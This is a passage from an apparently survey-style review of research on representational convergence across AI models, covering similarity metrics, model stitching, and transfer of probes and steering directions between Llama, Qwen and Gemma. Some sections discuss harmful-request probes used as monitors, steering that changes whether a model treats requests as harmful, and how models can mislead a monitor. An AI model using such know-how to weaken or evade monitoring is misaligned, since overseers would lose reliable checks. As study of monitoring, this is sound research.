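You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and uses them. To separate the two differences, You, Jang and colleagues used a global measure that ignores exact distances, based on the minimum spanning tree. This tree connects all *n* inputs using *n* − 1 links with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees.

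Across the same 204 pairs, tree overlap survived calibration and generally rose with model capability, much as neighbour overlap did. You and colleagues then gave less weight to a shared link if the two models disagreed on its length. If the lengths are *d*ₓ and *d*ᵧ, each relative to the typical large distance in its model, the weight is

exp(−|log *d*ₓ − log *d*ᵧ| / *τ*).

A smaller *τ* makes the test stricter, as the weight for a 10% difference in length shows.

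| *τ* | Weight for a 10% difference | Neighbour overlap remaining | Tree overlap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The fall in overlap is partly built into the formula. The trend with capability is more informative, and it also flattened as the test became stricter, for both neighbours and trees. You et al. conclude that models converge on structure, both local and global, much more than on distances. However, the strictest tests require very close agreement. The results in the first two rows would be consistent with typical differences of roughly 10–20% in length, so failing the test in the third row does not mean that the distances are unrelated.

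### Are the studies testing the same thing?

Shi and colleagues argue that much of the conflict arises because these studies test criteria of different strength. They call one criterion stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. Agreement on all distances is the strongest criterion in dispute. It implies agreement on the order of the distances, which implies agreement on both neighbours and spanning trees. Agreement on neighbours does not imply agreement on spanning trees, or vice versa. The original theory predicts agreement on all distances, but its main evidence concerns one of the weakest criteria.

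Two models can share all their neighbours and still differ in CKA. This would happen if a single curve converted every distance in one model into the corresponding distance in the other without changing their order. But Shi and colleagues found that such curves explain almost none of the difference between real vision and language models. After they fitted a straight line, allowing any increasing curve explained only about 0.1% more. The remaining disagreement is irregular, and a simple change of scale would not remove it.

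They also reconsidered each of the three critical studies. A fixed *k* is a finer test in a larger collection, so the drop that Koepke and colleagues found comes at least partly from the change of scale. In their own tests, each doubling of the collection reduced the typical overlap between vision and language models by about a third, compared with about 14% between vision models and less than 1% between copies of one language model trained from different random starts. The disagreement between images and text is therefore still real, and the uneven effect of scale fits the view that they share mainly coarse structure.

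The spanning tree is less global than it looks because it always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. If such a link were missing, adding it and removing a longer link from the resulting loop would shorten the tree. These nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared, so tree overlap largely repeats neighbour overlap with *k* = 1. The number of other shared links usually exceeded chance, but Shi and colleagues did not establish that it grows with model size.

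Shi and colleagues' reply to Gröger and colleagues concerns the calibration of a best-layer score. Calibration can reverse a trend if the chance level rises faster than the score. Shi and colleagues measured how the best CKA over all pairs of layers changed with model size in four families, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1.

| Language model family | Trend with size, raw CKA | Trend after calibration |
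|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score in the first three families, but more slowly in Pythia, where the trend remained. When Shi and colleagues instead calibrated CKA at a fixed layer, either the middle or the last, the trend kept its direction in all four families. The loss of the CKA trend may therefore come from the method rather than the models.

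This makes global convergence an open question again but does not prove it. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA trends rest on three model sizes each, too few for statistical significance. Trends can also depend on seemingly minor choices in how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before scaling every activation to the same length. With clipping, both CKA and mKNN, the neighbour-overlap measure that had held up under every calibration, rose with size in the middle layers of BLOOMZ, with trends of 0.70 and 0.84. Without clipping, both trends reversed, to −1.00 and −0.92.

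### Shared attributes

Why would models agree on neighbours more than on distances? Bangachev and colleagues suggest that every model records roughly the same attributes of an input, but in its own way. They build on the linear representation hypothesis, according to which an activation is approximately a sum of directions, one for each attribute:

*f*(*x*) = *m*₁*a*₁ + *m*₂*a*₂ + … + noise.

The sum includes only the attributes that the input *x* has. The directions *a* and the strengths *m* depend on the model, but the input's attributes do not. If the directions are nearly perpendicular, inputs with many attributes in common are close together in every model.

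Suppose a photograph of a dog on a beach has the attributes dog, outdoors and sand, one of a dog in snow has dog, outdoors and snow, and one of a cat on a sofa has cat, indoors and sofa. If the attributes' directions are perpendicular and every strength is 1, the squared distance is 2 between the two dog pictures and 6 between either of them and the cat picture. If a model instead gives "dog" a strength of 3, the squared distances are 2 and 14. The dog pictures are still each other's nearest neighbours, but the cat picture is now about 2.6 times as far from each of them as they are from each other, up from about 1.7 times.

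To test this idea, Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of language, text-embedding, image and multimodal models with up to 4 billion parameters. Models generally shared more neighbours when compared using the resulting features instead of the raw activations, especially if one model processed images and the other text. However, they had removed features that were active on more than 10% of inputs, which may account for some of the increase.

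They also compared how text models represent common and rare English words. Models agreed less on rarer words, and the loss of agreement was roughly proportional to 1/√*f*, where *f* is the word's frequency. Random errors in an estimate usually shrink at this rate as the number of examples grows. Better models might therefore agree more just because they have seen more data and make smaller errors.

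This account can explain why models share neighbours without sharing distances, but it doesn't guarantee that two models use the same set of attributes. The disagreement between images and text on fine details suggests that their sets overlap only partly.

### Would agreement show that models represent reality?

Agreement between models does not show that they represent the world correctly. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate this with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. An internal state that normally responds to dogs may also respond to a horse in poor light, so it is unclear whether the state represents dogs or anything that looks like a dog under those conditions. We could not tell which from a similarity score, even if two models shared the state exactly. Landau and Keren argue that we would also need to know how the rest of the model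 uses the state. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) likewise accepts that models are becoming aligned but finds the Platonic interpretation unmotivated.

A weaker version of the hypothesis avoids this objection. Models may converge on similar statistics of their data, including any misconceptions the data repeat. This version is enough for comparing the internals of language models.

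### From best-matching layers to processing stages

Most of this evidence bears little on whether models process information in the same order. The usual score is the highest one over all pairs of layers, so shuffling one model's layers would leave it unchanged even though the order of processing would be different.

Herbst and colleagues are an exception, because they show the scores for every pair of layers in a few pairs of models. DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B agreed mainly in their later layers, with a peak score of 0.143 between DINOv3's layer 21 and Qwen3-8B's layer 30. This makes sense if early layers deal with features specific to images or to text. The scores for two vision models instead formed three broad blocks of similar layers along the diagonal, as we would expect if the models shared three processing stages. Qwen3-8B and a text-embedding model had an overlap of about 0.5 across many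 pairs of early and middle layers, which suggests a long shared stretch of processing without finer divisions. But these scores use activations averaged over all tokens of a caption, which may hide differences between layers.

The comparison with vision models also understates how similar language models are to one another. In the ImageNet experiment, six language models from several families largely agreed on the fine differences between captions of the same kind of object, with correlations of 0.94–0.98. Language models may therefore still be becoming more alike even if their agreement with DINOv2 has levelled off. To find out whether their stages are converging, researchers could compare all layers of increasingly capable language models from different families and check whether the diagonal becomes sharper.

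Two other studies look more directly at what layers do. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) examines how activations affect a model's output. At a chosen layer, each word has a direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce it. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, also approximately matched the directions for other words between models. When the researchers took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to a vision–language model's activations for one region of an image, that model's output named a different object there. This is evidence that models use some of the structure they share, but a match at one layer does not show the order of their processing steps.

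Doshi and colleagues offer an explanation that does involve order. In their artificial languages, the best way to predict the next token is to work up from the tokens to the abstract symbols behind them and then back down, which would explain why translated sentences were most alike in the middle layers. The theory also predicts that translated sentences should look more alike if we subtract from each layer everything that a linear map can predict from the layer before, leaving only what the layer newly computes. Doshi and colleagues confirmed this in pretrained language models. They compared languages, not model families, but the same subtraction could show whether corresponding layers of two families add similar information.

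## Can the first half of one model run into the second half of another?

Stitching tests whether one model can use another's activations, which a similarity score does not. Researchers run text through the first layers of one model, convert the resulting activations with a small fitted map, and feed them into the last layers of another model. If the combined model predicts text well, the second model's layers can use what the first model computed.

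For two language models, A and B, the steps are as follows.

1. Choose a cut after some layer of A and another after some layer of B.
2. Place a map between the two cuts. It is usually affine, which means that it multiplies the activation by a matrix *P* and adds a constant vector *c*.
3. Fit *P* and *c* on a sample of text, and keep every weight of A and B fixed.
4. Compare the combined model's predictions on new text with those of A and B.

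Let *u* be A's activation at its cut, *v* the activation that B itself would have at its own cut for the same text, and *G* the rest of B, from the cut to the output. The combined model computes

output = *G*(*uP* + *c*).

There are two main ways to fit the map. Direct matching minimises ‖*uP* + *c* − *v*‖², so the map has to reproduce B's own activation. Task-loss matching minimises the error of the final output, so the activation at the cut can be anything that leads to the right answer.

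If A's activations hold 4,096 numbers and B's hold 3,584, *P* has about 14.7 million entries, or about 0.2% of the number of weights in a 7-billion-weight model. The map also treats each token separately, so it can't add context that A's layers didn't include.

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 for image networks. They joined networks with different designs or different training images and called the result a "Franken-CNN" (CNN stands for convolutional neural network), according to *NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026). In 2021, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak revived stitching to compare representations. Their networks shared a design but differed in random starting weights, width, amount of training or training objective.

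### Joining two language models

The easiest case is two models from the same family. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used direct matching to fit affine maps in both directions between a smaller and a larger model. They measured the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the actual next token.

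| Smaller model | Larger model | Loss of smaller | Loss of larger | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | Pythia-160m | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

All six combinations work, in that their losses are below the roughly 10.8 that would come from guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens. But each combination predicts worse than both of the models it came from. When the first half of the smaller Gemma feeds into the second half of the larger one, the loss is 0.92 higher than the larger model's own. This means the combination gives the actual next token only about 40% as much probability as the larger model does, on a geometric average.

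The map does not seem to destroy much information. Chen and colleagues also converted the smaller Gemma's activations into the larger model's coordinates, converted them back, and ran the smaller model's remaining layers on the result. The loss was 2.53, compared with 2.52 originally. This was expected, because they had trained the two maps partly to undo each other, but it shows that the converted activations kept nearly all the information the smaller model needed. The larger model's later layers could not make full use of that information.

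Baek, Li and Tegmark (*Generalization from Starvation*, 2024) stitched together models from different families as well as from the same family. They used Meta's OPT models, Pythia models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and trained linear maps on next-token prediction. Mistral and Llama have different tokenizers, so the first part of a combined model reads the text in its own tokens. The map then has to help the second part predict the first token of the remaining text, as split by the second model's tokenizer.

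When Baek and colleagues cut both models at the same relative depth, stitching worked over a wide range of depths, with losses slightly higher than the originals'. Mistral joined to Llama at 60% of the depth produced grammatical but repetitive sentences about planning a school homecoming. Two Pythia models joined at 20% produced a fluent description of functional MRI as a way to image the heart, though it is mainly used to study the brain. A small Pythia model might have made that mistake without stitching, but fluent text is a lenient test of whether stitching works.

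Baek and colleagues also joined layers at different relative depths. The embedding layer was extremely hard to join to any other position. Middle layers could be joined to many positions, but results got worse towards the last layers. They see this as a sign that different models form concepts in the early and middle layers and turn to predicting the next token near the end, as in the four-stage account.

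However, one of their combinations ran the first 16 layers of Pythia-410m into the last 22 layers of Pythia-1.4b. Both models have 24 layers, so activations from two-thirds of the way through one model entered near the start of the other. The combined model has 38 layers and presumably repeats some of the middle processing. The activations evidently retained enough information about the tokens for the second model to start again, which does not require the two cuts to be at the same stage. The revised version of the paper, *Investigating Representation Universality*, scores stitches by the relative rise in loss and says only that the evidence might support universality.

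Kotama and colleagues joined a transformer, Tulu-Pythia-6.9b, to RWKV-4-Raven-7B, a recurrent model that carries a fixed-size summary from token to token instead of using ordinary attention. They deliberately chose models with the same tokenizer, 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. Both models were trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text. A single converter for all 32 layers translated each model's activations into a common space and back. Training brought the two models' representations of the same token close together in that space.

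When a trained converter passed activations from the first 5 layers of Pythia to the last 27 of RWKV, accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not differ significantly from RWKV's own. None of the combinations matched Pythia, the stronger model. On Wikipedia text, which the converter had not seen in training, next-token prediction became much worse. The 5-layer result shows that RWKV can start from converted transformer activations, but RWKV's own layers still did most of the processing.

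### Answers through another model's output layer

In an extreme form of stitching, the first model runs every step except the last. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, used an affine map to connect one model's final activations to another model's unembedding matrix. They fitted the map on 4,000 examples and tested it on 100 questions from the MMLU exam, where guessing would score about 25%.

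| First model | Unembedding taken from | First model alone | Second model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | 70% | 58% | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 70% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | 58% | 42% | 58% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | 42% | 58% | 36% |

The combined model's accuracy tracks that of the first model. Qwen with Llama's unembedding is more accurate than Llama alone, because Qwen has already computed the answer and Llama's matrix only converts it into a token. Gorbett and Jana therefore describe the compatibility as a property of the output space, not as evidence of shared reasoning.

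On longer answers, which were harder, two AI judges gave the best combinations 3.9 to 4.7 points out of 10 and the large original models 6.5 to 7.1. Among 23 pairs of models with at least 4 billion parameters, quality correlated strongly (*r* = 0.90) with how often the two tokenizers split text the same way. The Qwen and Llama tokenizers matched on 92.5% of tokens, and the models worked well together. Gemma's tokenizer matched those of other families on less than 24%, and those combinations failed. This dependence on tokenizers makes sense for a map into the unembedding, since the final activation encodes scores for one particular vocabulary.

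Gorbett and Jana then repeated the test with activations from a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way up Qwen and Llama. Accuracy was 0% in both directions at these depths and rose only in the last one or two layers. They conclude that no earlier layer has a simple linear counterpart, which seems to contradict the results of stitching Mistral and Llama together.

But they describe passing the converted activations through the second model's output layer and don't mention running its remaining layers first. If they skipped those layers, we should expect the zeros, because even Llama's own activations from layer 16 are not in the form that its unembedding needs. The test would then have the same weakness as the logit lens. Decoding Llama's layer 16 activations without conversion would have shown how much of the failure had to do with Qwen. They also fitted the maps to activations, whereas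 Baek and colleagues trained theirs on next-token prediction, which can succeed more easily.

### Linear and more flexible maps

Researchers have compared kinds of stitches more systematically in vision models. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, joined DINOv2 with SigLIP2, a vision model that learned from both images and text. Both have 24 layers. The researchers cut both models after the same layer and tried three kinds of stitch:

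- a linear map;
- an MLP with two layers, which can also bend the space but still works on one image patch at a time;
- the first model's own next layer with a LoRA adjustment, a small trainable change to its weights, which can also move information between patches.

The table shows how accurately the combinations classified satellite photographs.

| Direction | Stitch | Cut after layer 2 | Cut after layer 14 | Cut after layer 22 |
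|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 into SigLIP2 | Linear | 26.1% | 66.5% | 69.6% |
| | MLP | 51.7% | 68.0% | 71.8% |
| | LoRA | 49.1% | 61.7% | 67.3% |
| SigLIP2 into DINOv2 | Linear | 50.3% | 65.7% | 71.9% |
| | MLP | 53.8% | 69.6% | 72.2% |
| | LoRA | 48.3% | 65.3% | 65.0% |

The MLP beat the linear map in ten of twelve comparisons, counting three further cuts. In most cases the difference was a few points, so the linear map captured most of what the MLP could use. The exception was the cut after layer 2 from DINOv2 into SigLIP2, where the MLP almost doubled the linear map's accuracy. The LoRA stitch is the most flexible of the three but usually did worse than the MLP.

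Every combination cut after layer 14 or layer 22 scored higher than either original model with a new linear classifier on top (46.7% for DINOv2 and 53.5% for SigLIP2). Some of this gain could come from the stitch rather than from compatibility between the models, because the stitch itself can learn to recognise satellite photographs. To test this, Mai and colleagues inserted the same kind of MLP into a single model, between its own earlier and later layers. After layer 22, these self-stitches scored 69.9% and 68.9%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the stitch, and joining two different models added only about two points to the better self-stitch's score.

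The self-stitches also show that stitching can fail for reasons unrelated to the models' similarity. DINOv2 stitched to itself after layer 6 scored 41.5%, less than the original model with a linear classifier, even though passing the activations on unchanged would not have lowered the score. The training method also affects the score. When an MLP connected DINOv2 to SigLIP2 after layer 2, training it only on the classification task gave 25.1%. The same MLP reached 51.7% when Mai and colleagues trained it first to reproduce SigLIP2's final activations and then on the task.

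### Right answers from unnatural activations

The main objection to stitching concerns maps trained on the task. Suppose B tells cats from dogs and A's activation already contains the answer. The map only has to send every cat to one activation that makes B answer "cat" and every dog to another that makes it answer "dog". The combined model would score perfectly, even though B might never produce either activation by itself and the differences among cats could be lost at the cut.

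*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* tested whether the best-performing stitch identifies the right layer, which is the layer itself within one network and the layer at the same position between two copies. The researchers trained ten copies each of a convolutional network and a small vision transformer to sort images into ten classes, then stitched every layer to every other.

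| Method | Itself, convolutional | Itself, transformer | Counterpart, convolutional | Counterpart, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Linear CKA, for comparison | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

Task-loss matching often failed even to match a layer with itself. Its training started from the map found by direct matching, which always passes this test, so the further training caused the failure. The researchers also trained detectors to recognise activations that a layer would not normally receive. For most task-trained stitches, the detectors could separate the converted activations from natural ones almost perfectly. When direct matching gave good accuracy, the converted activations looked natural.

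Direct matching is therefore safer, but it is still poor at finding corresponding layers in transformers. A random guess among 12 layers would be right about 8% of the time, so 12% accuracy is a weak result for copies of the same model.

A successful stitch may be harder to explain away for next-token prediction than for image classification, because the map has to get thousands of possible tokens right instead of ten classes. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* supports this in principle. It proves that two representations that are equally informative about a detailed task are also equally informative about any coarser version of it, but the reverse need not hold.

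But the residual stream gives a task-trained map an easy way around B's later layers. In most recent language models, each block normalises its input, so making the activation larger does not make the block's update larger. If the map multiplies an activation *w* by a large number *s*, the final sum is

*sw* + (update 1) + (update 2) + …

As *s* grows, the updates matter less, and the last normalisation removes *s*. B's unembedding then acts on *w* almost as though the later layers were absent. A mid-depth stitch could therefore do little more than translate A's early prediction into B's vocabulary.

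Researchers can check whether B's later layers contribute to the stitch's predictions by fitting a second map from the same layer of A directly to B's unembedding. If the stitch predicts text no better than this direct map, B's later layers have contributed nothing. Baek and colleagues trained their maps on next-token prediction but didn't report this comparison, so their losses alone don't show how much the combined model used Llama's later layers.

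### Stricter tests

Even if the activations look natural, two models may rely on different evidence. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* adds a test of which differences between inputs each model ignores:

1. Take an ordinary image and record the first model's activation at the cut.
2. Start from random noise and adjust its pixels until the first model produces nearly the same activation. To that model, the two images are now almost indistinguishable.
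3. Repeat this for every training image, and fit the map so that the combined model reproduces the second model's own outputs for the synthetic images.
4. Test the combined model on ordinary images.

If the second model ignores the same differences between images as the first, it responds to a synthetic image as it would to the original, and a map trained on synthetic images also works on ordinary ones. Otherwise, the synthetic images are misleading training examples.

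In one experiment, the researchers trained the first model on photographs with one added pixel whose colour revealed the class. The model relied on this pixel so heavily that it did little better than chance on ordinary photographs. They then stitched it to a model trained on ordinary photographs. The two models scored as highly similar in the deep layers under standard stitching, but the similarity fell to chance in the stricter test.

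Two language models that reached the same answer from different cues could mislead a monitor in a similar way. However, the experiments used only image classifiers, and the method is hard to apply to text because tokens, unlike pixels, cannot be changed gradually.

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, objects that a standard stitch runs in one direction only, and that it can use parts of an activation that have no effect on the first model's behaviour. Grant instead learns one rotation for each model, so that the information that affects behaviour occupies known coordinates. If *R* and *S* are the rotations for A and B, and *D* selects the shared coordinates, then replacing that part of B's activation *v* with the corresponding part of A's activation *u* gives

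*v*(new) = *S*⁻¹[(*I* − *D*)*Sv* + *DRu*],

where *u* and *v* are column vectors and *I* is the identity matrix.

Suppose that models A and B each count objects and then produce one response per object. If A has seen five objects and B three, B should produce five responses after A's count replaces its own. The rest of B's activation stays the same, so the test shows whether the models share this particular quantity. The rotations have to work in both directions and within each model. Grant tried this on small recurrent networks and transformers performing counting tasks, and found that recurrent models could encode numbers differently depending on the task. The method needs only one matrix per model, so comparing ten models takes ten rotations, whereas stitching every pair in both directions takes 90 maps.

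*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* explains what the result of a stitch measures. For a chosen family of maps, such as all affine ones, it defines the gap

gap = max(0, lowest loss of the combined model − loss of B).

The gap from model A into model B is the information about the answer that B's later layers can get from B's own activation but not from A's, even with the best map in the family of maps considered. For the two Gemma models, the results of Chen and colleagues imply a gap of at most 0.92 from the smaller model into the larger and at most 0.21 in the other direction. These are upper limits because direct matching doesn't search for the map with the lowest loss.

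A more flexible family of maps can only shrink the gap or leave it unchanged, so two models may count as different under linear maps but equivalent under MLPs. The gap can also depend on the direction of the map. Within a single network, layer 10's output can always replace layer 11's if the map is flexible enough, because layer 11 is such a map, but layer 11's output can't always replace layer 10's.

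### Do matching depths stitch better?

A successful stitch shows that a simple map can turn information in A's activation into a form B can use. This supports the third of the four claims about shared processing, that of usable activations. The evidence is stronger if direct matching also succeeds, if the combined model outperforms the shortcut to the unembedding, and if stitching works in both directions. Even all of this would not show that the two cuts are at the same stage, because B may be able to continue from several stages of A.

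A failed stitch is harder to interpret. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* accepts the failure of a task-trained stitch as evidence that two representations are functionally different, because training on the task gives the map every opportunity to succeed. The satellite results weaken this argument, since better training doubled the accuracy of a stitch that had seemed to fail. A stitch can also fail because the models use different tokenizers or because the map is too simple. A failure is better evidence about the two models if the same kind of stitch works when the first half of B feeds into B's own second half at the same cut.

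If stitching works in only one direction, the activations passed in the other direction lack something the receiving layers need. The model that works as the first half may have been cut at an earlier stage, where its activations still contain details that the other model has discarded. It may also be the better model. Mai and colleagues found that CLIP, an older and weaker vision model, worked well as the second half but limited the stronger models when it was the first half. They suggest that CLIP had lost information that the later layers could not restore.

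To test for shared stages, researchers need to know whether layers at matching depths stitch together better than layers at mismatched depths. Existing results give only limited evidence that they do. Baek and colleagues found that the embedding and last layers were hard to join to layers at other positions, but middle layers could be joined to many others. Chen and colleagues paired layers by SVCCA similarity. For Pythia, this matched layer 3 of a 6-layer model with layer 4 of a 12-layer model, so the best match was not at the same relative depth.

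*KLAS* (2026) compared two ways of choosing where to join Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3.2 3B. One counted layers, and the other compared the next-token predictions that probes could read from each layer. Models joined using the second method gave answers that shared slightly more words with the reference answers, with a ROUGE-1 score of 0.593 instead of 0.576 for the smaller combinations and 0.645 instead of 0.631 for the larger ones. The choice of layers therefore matters, but the differences are small and both models come from one family.

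A proper test would join every layer of A to every layer of B by direct matching, in both directions and for several pairs of families. The combined models would differ in their total number of layers, which could affect the loss, so researchers would also need to run the same tests with B stitched to itself. If B's layer 10 fed into its own layer 20 almost as well as its layer 19 did, then a good stitch from A's layer 10 to B's layer 20 would mostly reflect B's tolerance for skipped layers. But if B's layers worked well only when joined to their neighbours, and A's layers worked well only when joined to B at matching depths, the two models would have to share more than input and output formats.

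## Can a linear map carry features, probes and steering directions between models?

A stitch converts whole activations, but the same kind of map can also carry a single direction from one model to another. A probe uses a direction to read a property from an activation, while steering adds a direction to activations to change what the model does. These two uses need different transfer rules, and applying the wrong rule can make a direction fail in the second model when it would have worked under the right one.

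### Two transfer rules

Let *u* be model A's activation for some text and *v* model B's activation for the same text, both as row vectors. Researchers fit one map in each direction:

*v* ≈ *uP* + *c* and *u* ≈ *vR* + *e*.

A steering direction *d* is a displacement, because adding it moves A's activation from *u* to *u* + *d*. The matching activation in B then moves by

[(*u* + *d*)*P* + *c*] − [*uP* + *c*] = *dP*.

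So a steering direction goes forward through the map from A to B, and the constant cancels out.

A probe with weights *w* instead turns an activation into a score, *u* · *w*. In B there is no *u* to read, but the reverse map supplies an estimate of it:

*u* · *w* ≈ (*vR* + *e*) · *w* = *v* · (*wR*ᵀ) + *e* · *w*.

The probe for B therefore has the weights *wR*ᵀ, where *R*ᵀ is the transpose of the map from B to A. The last term is the same for every input, so it shifts a monitor's threshold but doesn't change its AUROC.

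Suppose that A's activation for a request is (*x*, *y*) and B's is (*x*, *y* − *x*). Then *P* has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), and *R* has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). A's probe for harmful requests has the weights (1, −1). The probe rule converts these weights to (0, −1). The steering rule, which is wrong for a probe, gives (1, −2).

| Request | Activation in A | Probe's score in A | Activation in B | Score in B, right rule | Score in B, wrong rule |
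|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, first | (10, 9) | 1 | (10, −1) | 1 | 12 |
| Harmful, second | (−6, −7) | 1 | (−6, −1) | 1 | −4 |
| Harmless, first | (1, 2) | −1 | (1, 1) | −1 | −1 |
| Harmless, second | (−1, 0) | −1 | (−1, 1) | −1 | −3 |

The right rule reproduces A's scores exactly. With the wrong rule, the AUROC falls from 1 to 0.5.

A common steering vector is the mean difference, the average activation of one class minus that of the other. Here it is (2, 0) in A, and adding it to a harmless request's activation raises the probe's score from −1 to 1. The steering rule turns it into (2, −2), which has the same effect in B. The probe rule leaves it at (2, 0), which changes only B's first number. If B's later layers use the second number to detect harmfulness, as its probe does, adding (2, 0) does not change whether B treats the request as harmful.

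The two rules give the same result when the map is a rotation or reflection *Q*. The reverse map is then *Q*ᵀ, so *wR*ᵀ = *wQ*, and the same matrix carries both probes and steering directions. If the map also scales every direction equally, the two results differ only in length. But if it stretches some directions more than others, or slants them as in this example, the rules give different answers.

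### Transfer between Llama, Qwen and Gemma

In November 2026, Sadeghi and Becker applied both rules to all six ordered pairs of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted the maps by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The fitting data consisted of 12,800 neutral texts, made by using each of 6,400 Wikipedia sentences once in full and once cut in half. It included none of the texts that defined the two main concepts. True and false answers to TruthfulQA questions defined truthfulness, and Yelp reviews defined sentiment.

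In each model, they computed a range of directions,

*w* = (Σ + *λI*)⁻¹*m*,

where *m* is the mean difference, as a column, and Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class. When *λ* is large, *w* points along the mean difference. When it is small, *w* turns away from directions in which examples of the same class vary widely, since that variation would blur the score. In the example above, the mean difference is useless as a probe because the first number varies so much within the harmful class. Turning away from that variation gives the direction of the perfect probe, (1, −1).

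The best probes and the best steering directions also differed in real models. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96–0.98, but the best steering directions always lay closer to the mean difference than the probes did. For truthfulness, steering with a direction at or near the best probe changed the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as steering with the mean difference. This comparison held the side effect constant, measured as the average change in the model's next-token predictions on 200 unrelated sentences. Otherwise, a direction could look better just because it disturbed the model more.

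Sadeghi and Becker then transferred each model's probe and mean difference, and compared them with the receiving model's own:

probe retention = (AUROC of transferred probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of own probe − 0.5),

steering retention = effect of transferred direction / effect of own direction.

| Transfer | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
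| Llama to Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama to Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen to Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance AUROC, and steering directions kept 44–93% of their effect. The probe did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

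The choice of rule mattered most when Gemma was involved. Under the wrong rule, probes transferred into Gemma kept between −10% and 17%, where a negative figure means an AUROC below 0.5, and steering directions taken from Gemma kept between −13% and 7%. Gemma's mean difference steers the model but has an AUROC of only about 0.6 for either concept, so its probes and steering directions differ especially widely.

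Probes transferred surprisingly well with a single rotation, an orthogonal Procrustes map fitted on the same neutral texts. They kept 80–95% of their performance in ten of the comparisons. The exceptions were the two transfers of sentiment probes into Gemma, which kept 57% and 76%.

### How firm is the difference?

The AUROC figures make the transferred probes look better than they are. Near its maximum of 1, the AUROC changes little even when the two classes move much closer together. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the distance between the class averages, in standard deviations, is

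*d*′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A probe with an AUROC of 0.97 has a *d*′ of about 2.66. If the transfer reduces this by 30%, the AUROC is still 0.906, which counts as 86% retention. On the *d*′ scale, the transferred probes kept 65–79% of the separation. They still beat steering in nine of the 12 comparisons, including all six for truthfulness, but the gap was smaller.

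Sadeghi and Becker also decided before running the experiment that retention of at least 80% would count as strong and anything below 50% as weak. Only the transfer of truthfulness from Llama to Gemma combined a strong probe with weak steering. The probe and steering were both strong in two sentiment transfers, from Llama to Qwen and from Gemma to Qwen. The other nine comparisons were inconclusive, mostly because steering fell between the two thresholds. The 12 comparisons are not independent, since they involve only three models and a peculiarity of any one model would affect eight of them.

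The clearest support comes from a third concept, whether a model will fail to find the correct answer to a factual question. Probes for this concept scored further below the maximum. After transfer, they kept 82–92% of their separation, while steering directions kept only 30–79% of their effect on how often the receiving model replaced an uncertain wrong answer with "I don't know". The probe kept the larger share in all six pairs. However, the models already abstained on most of the questions they failed to answer correctly, so the direction may have more to do with abstaining than with lacking knowledge.

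The comparison also uses two different directions, the best probe and the mean difference. When Sadeghi and Becker used one intermediate direction for both probing and steering, with *λ* at ten times the average variance within a class, probes kept roughly 80–100%. Steering kept 63–85% of its effect for sentiment. For truthfulness, it kept nearly all of its effect in three pairs and 40–50% in the other three. Part of the original gap therefore comes from using a steering direction that transfers poorly, but a gap remains in many pairs.

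### Moving features between sizes of one family

Chen and colleagues had earlier used the same rules within the GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma 2 families, with the affine maps from their stitching experiments. They also transferred sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Each feature has a set of weights that detects it and a direction that writes it back:

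strength of feature *i* = *σ*(*u* · *w*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ), and *u* ≈ Σᵢ (strength of feature *i*) × *d*ᵢ + constant,

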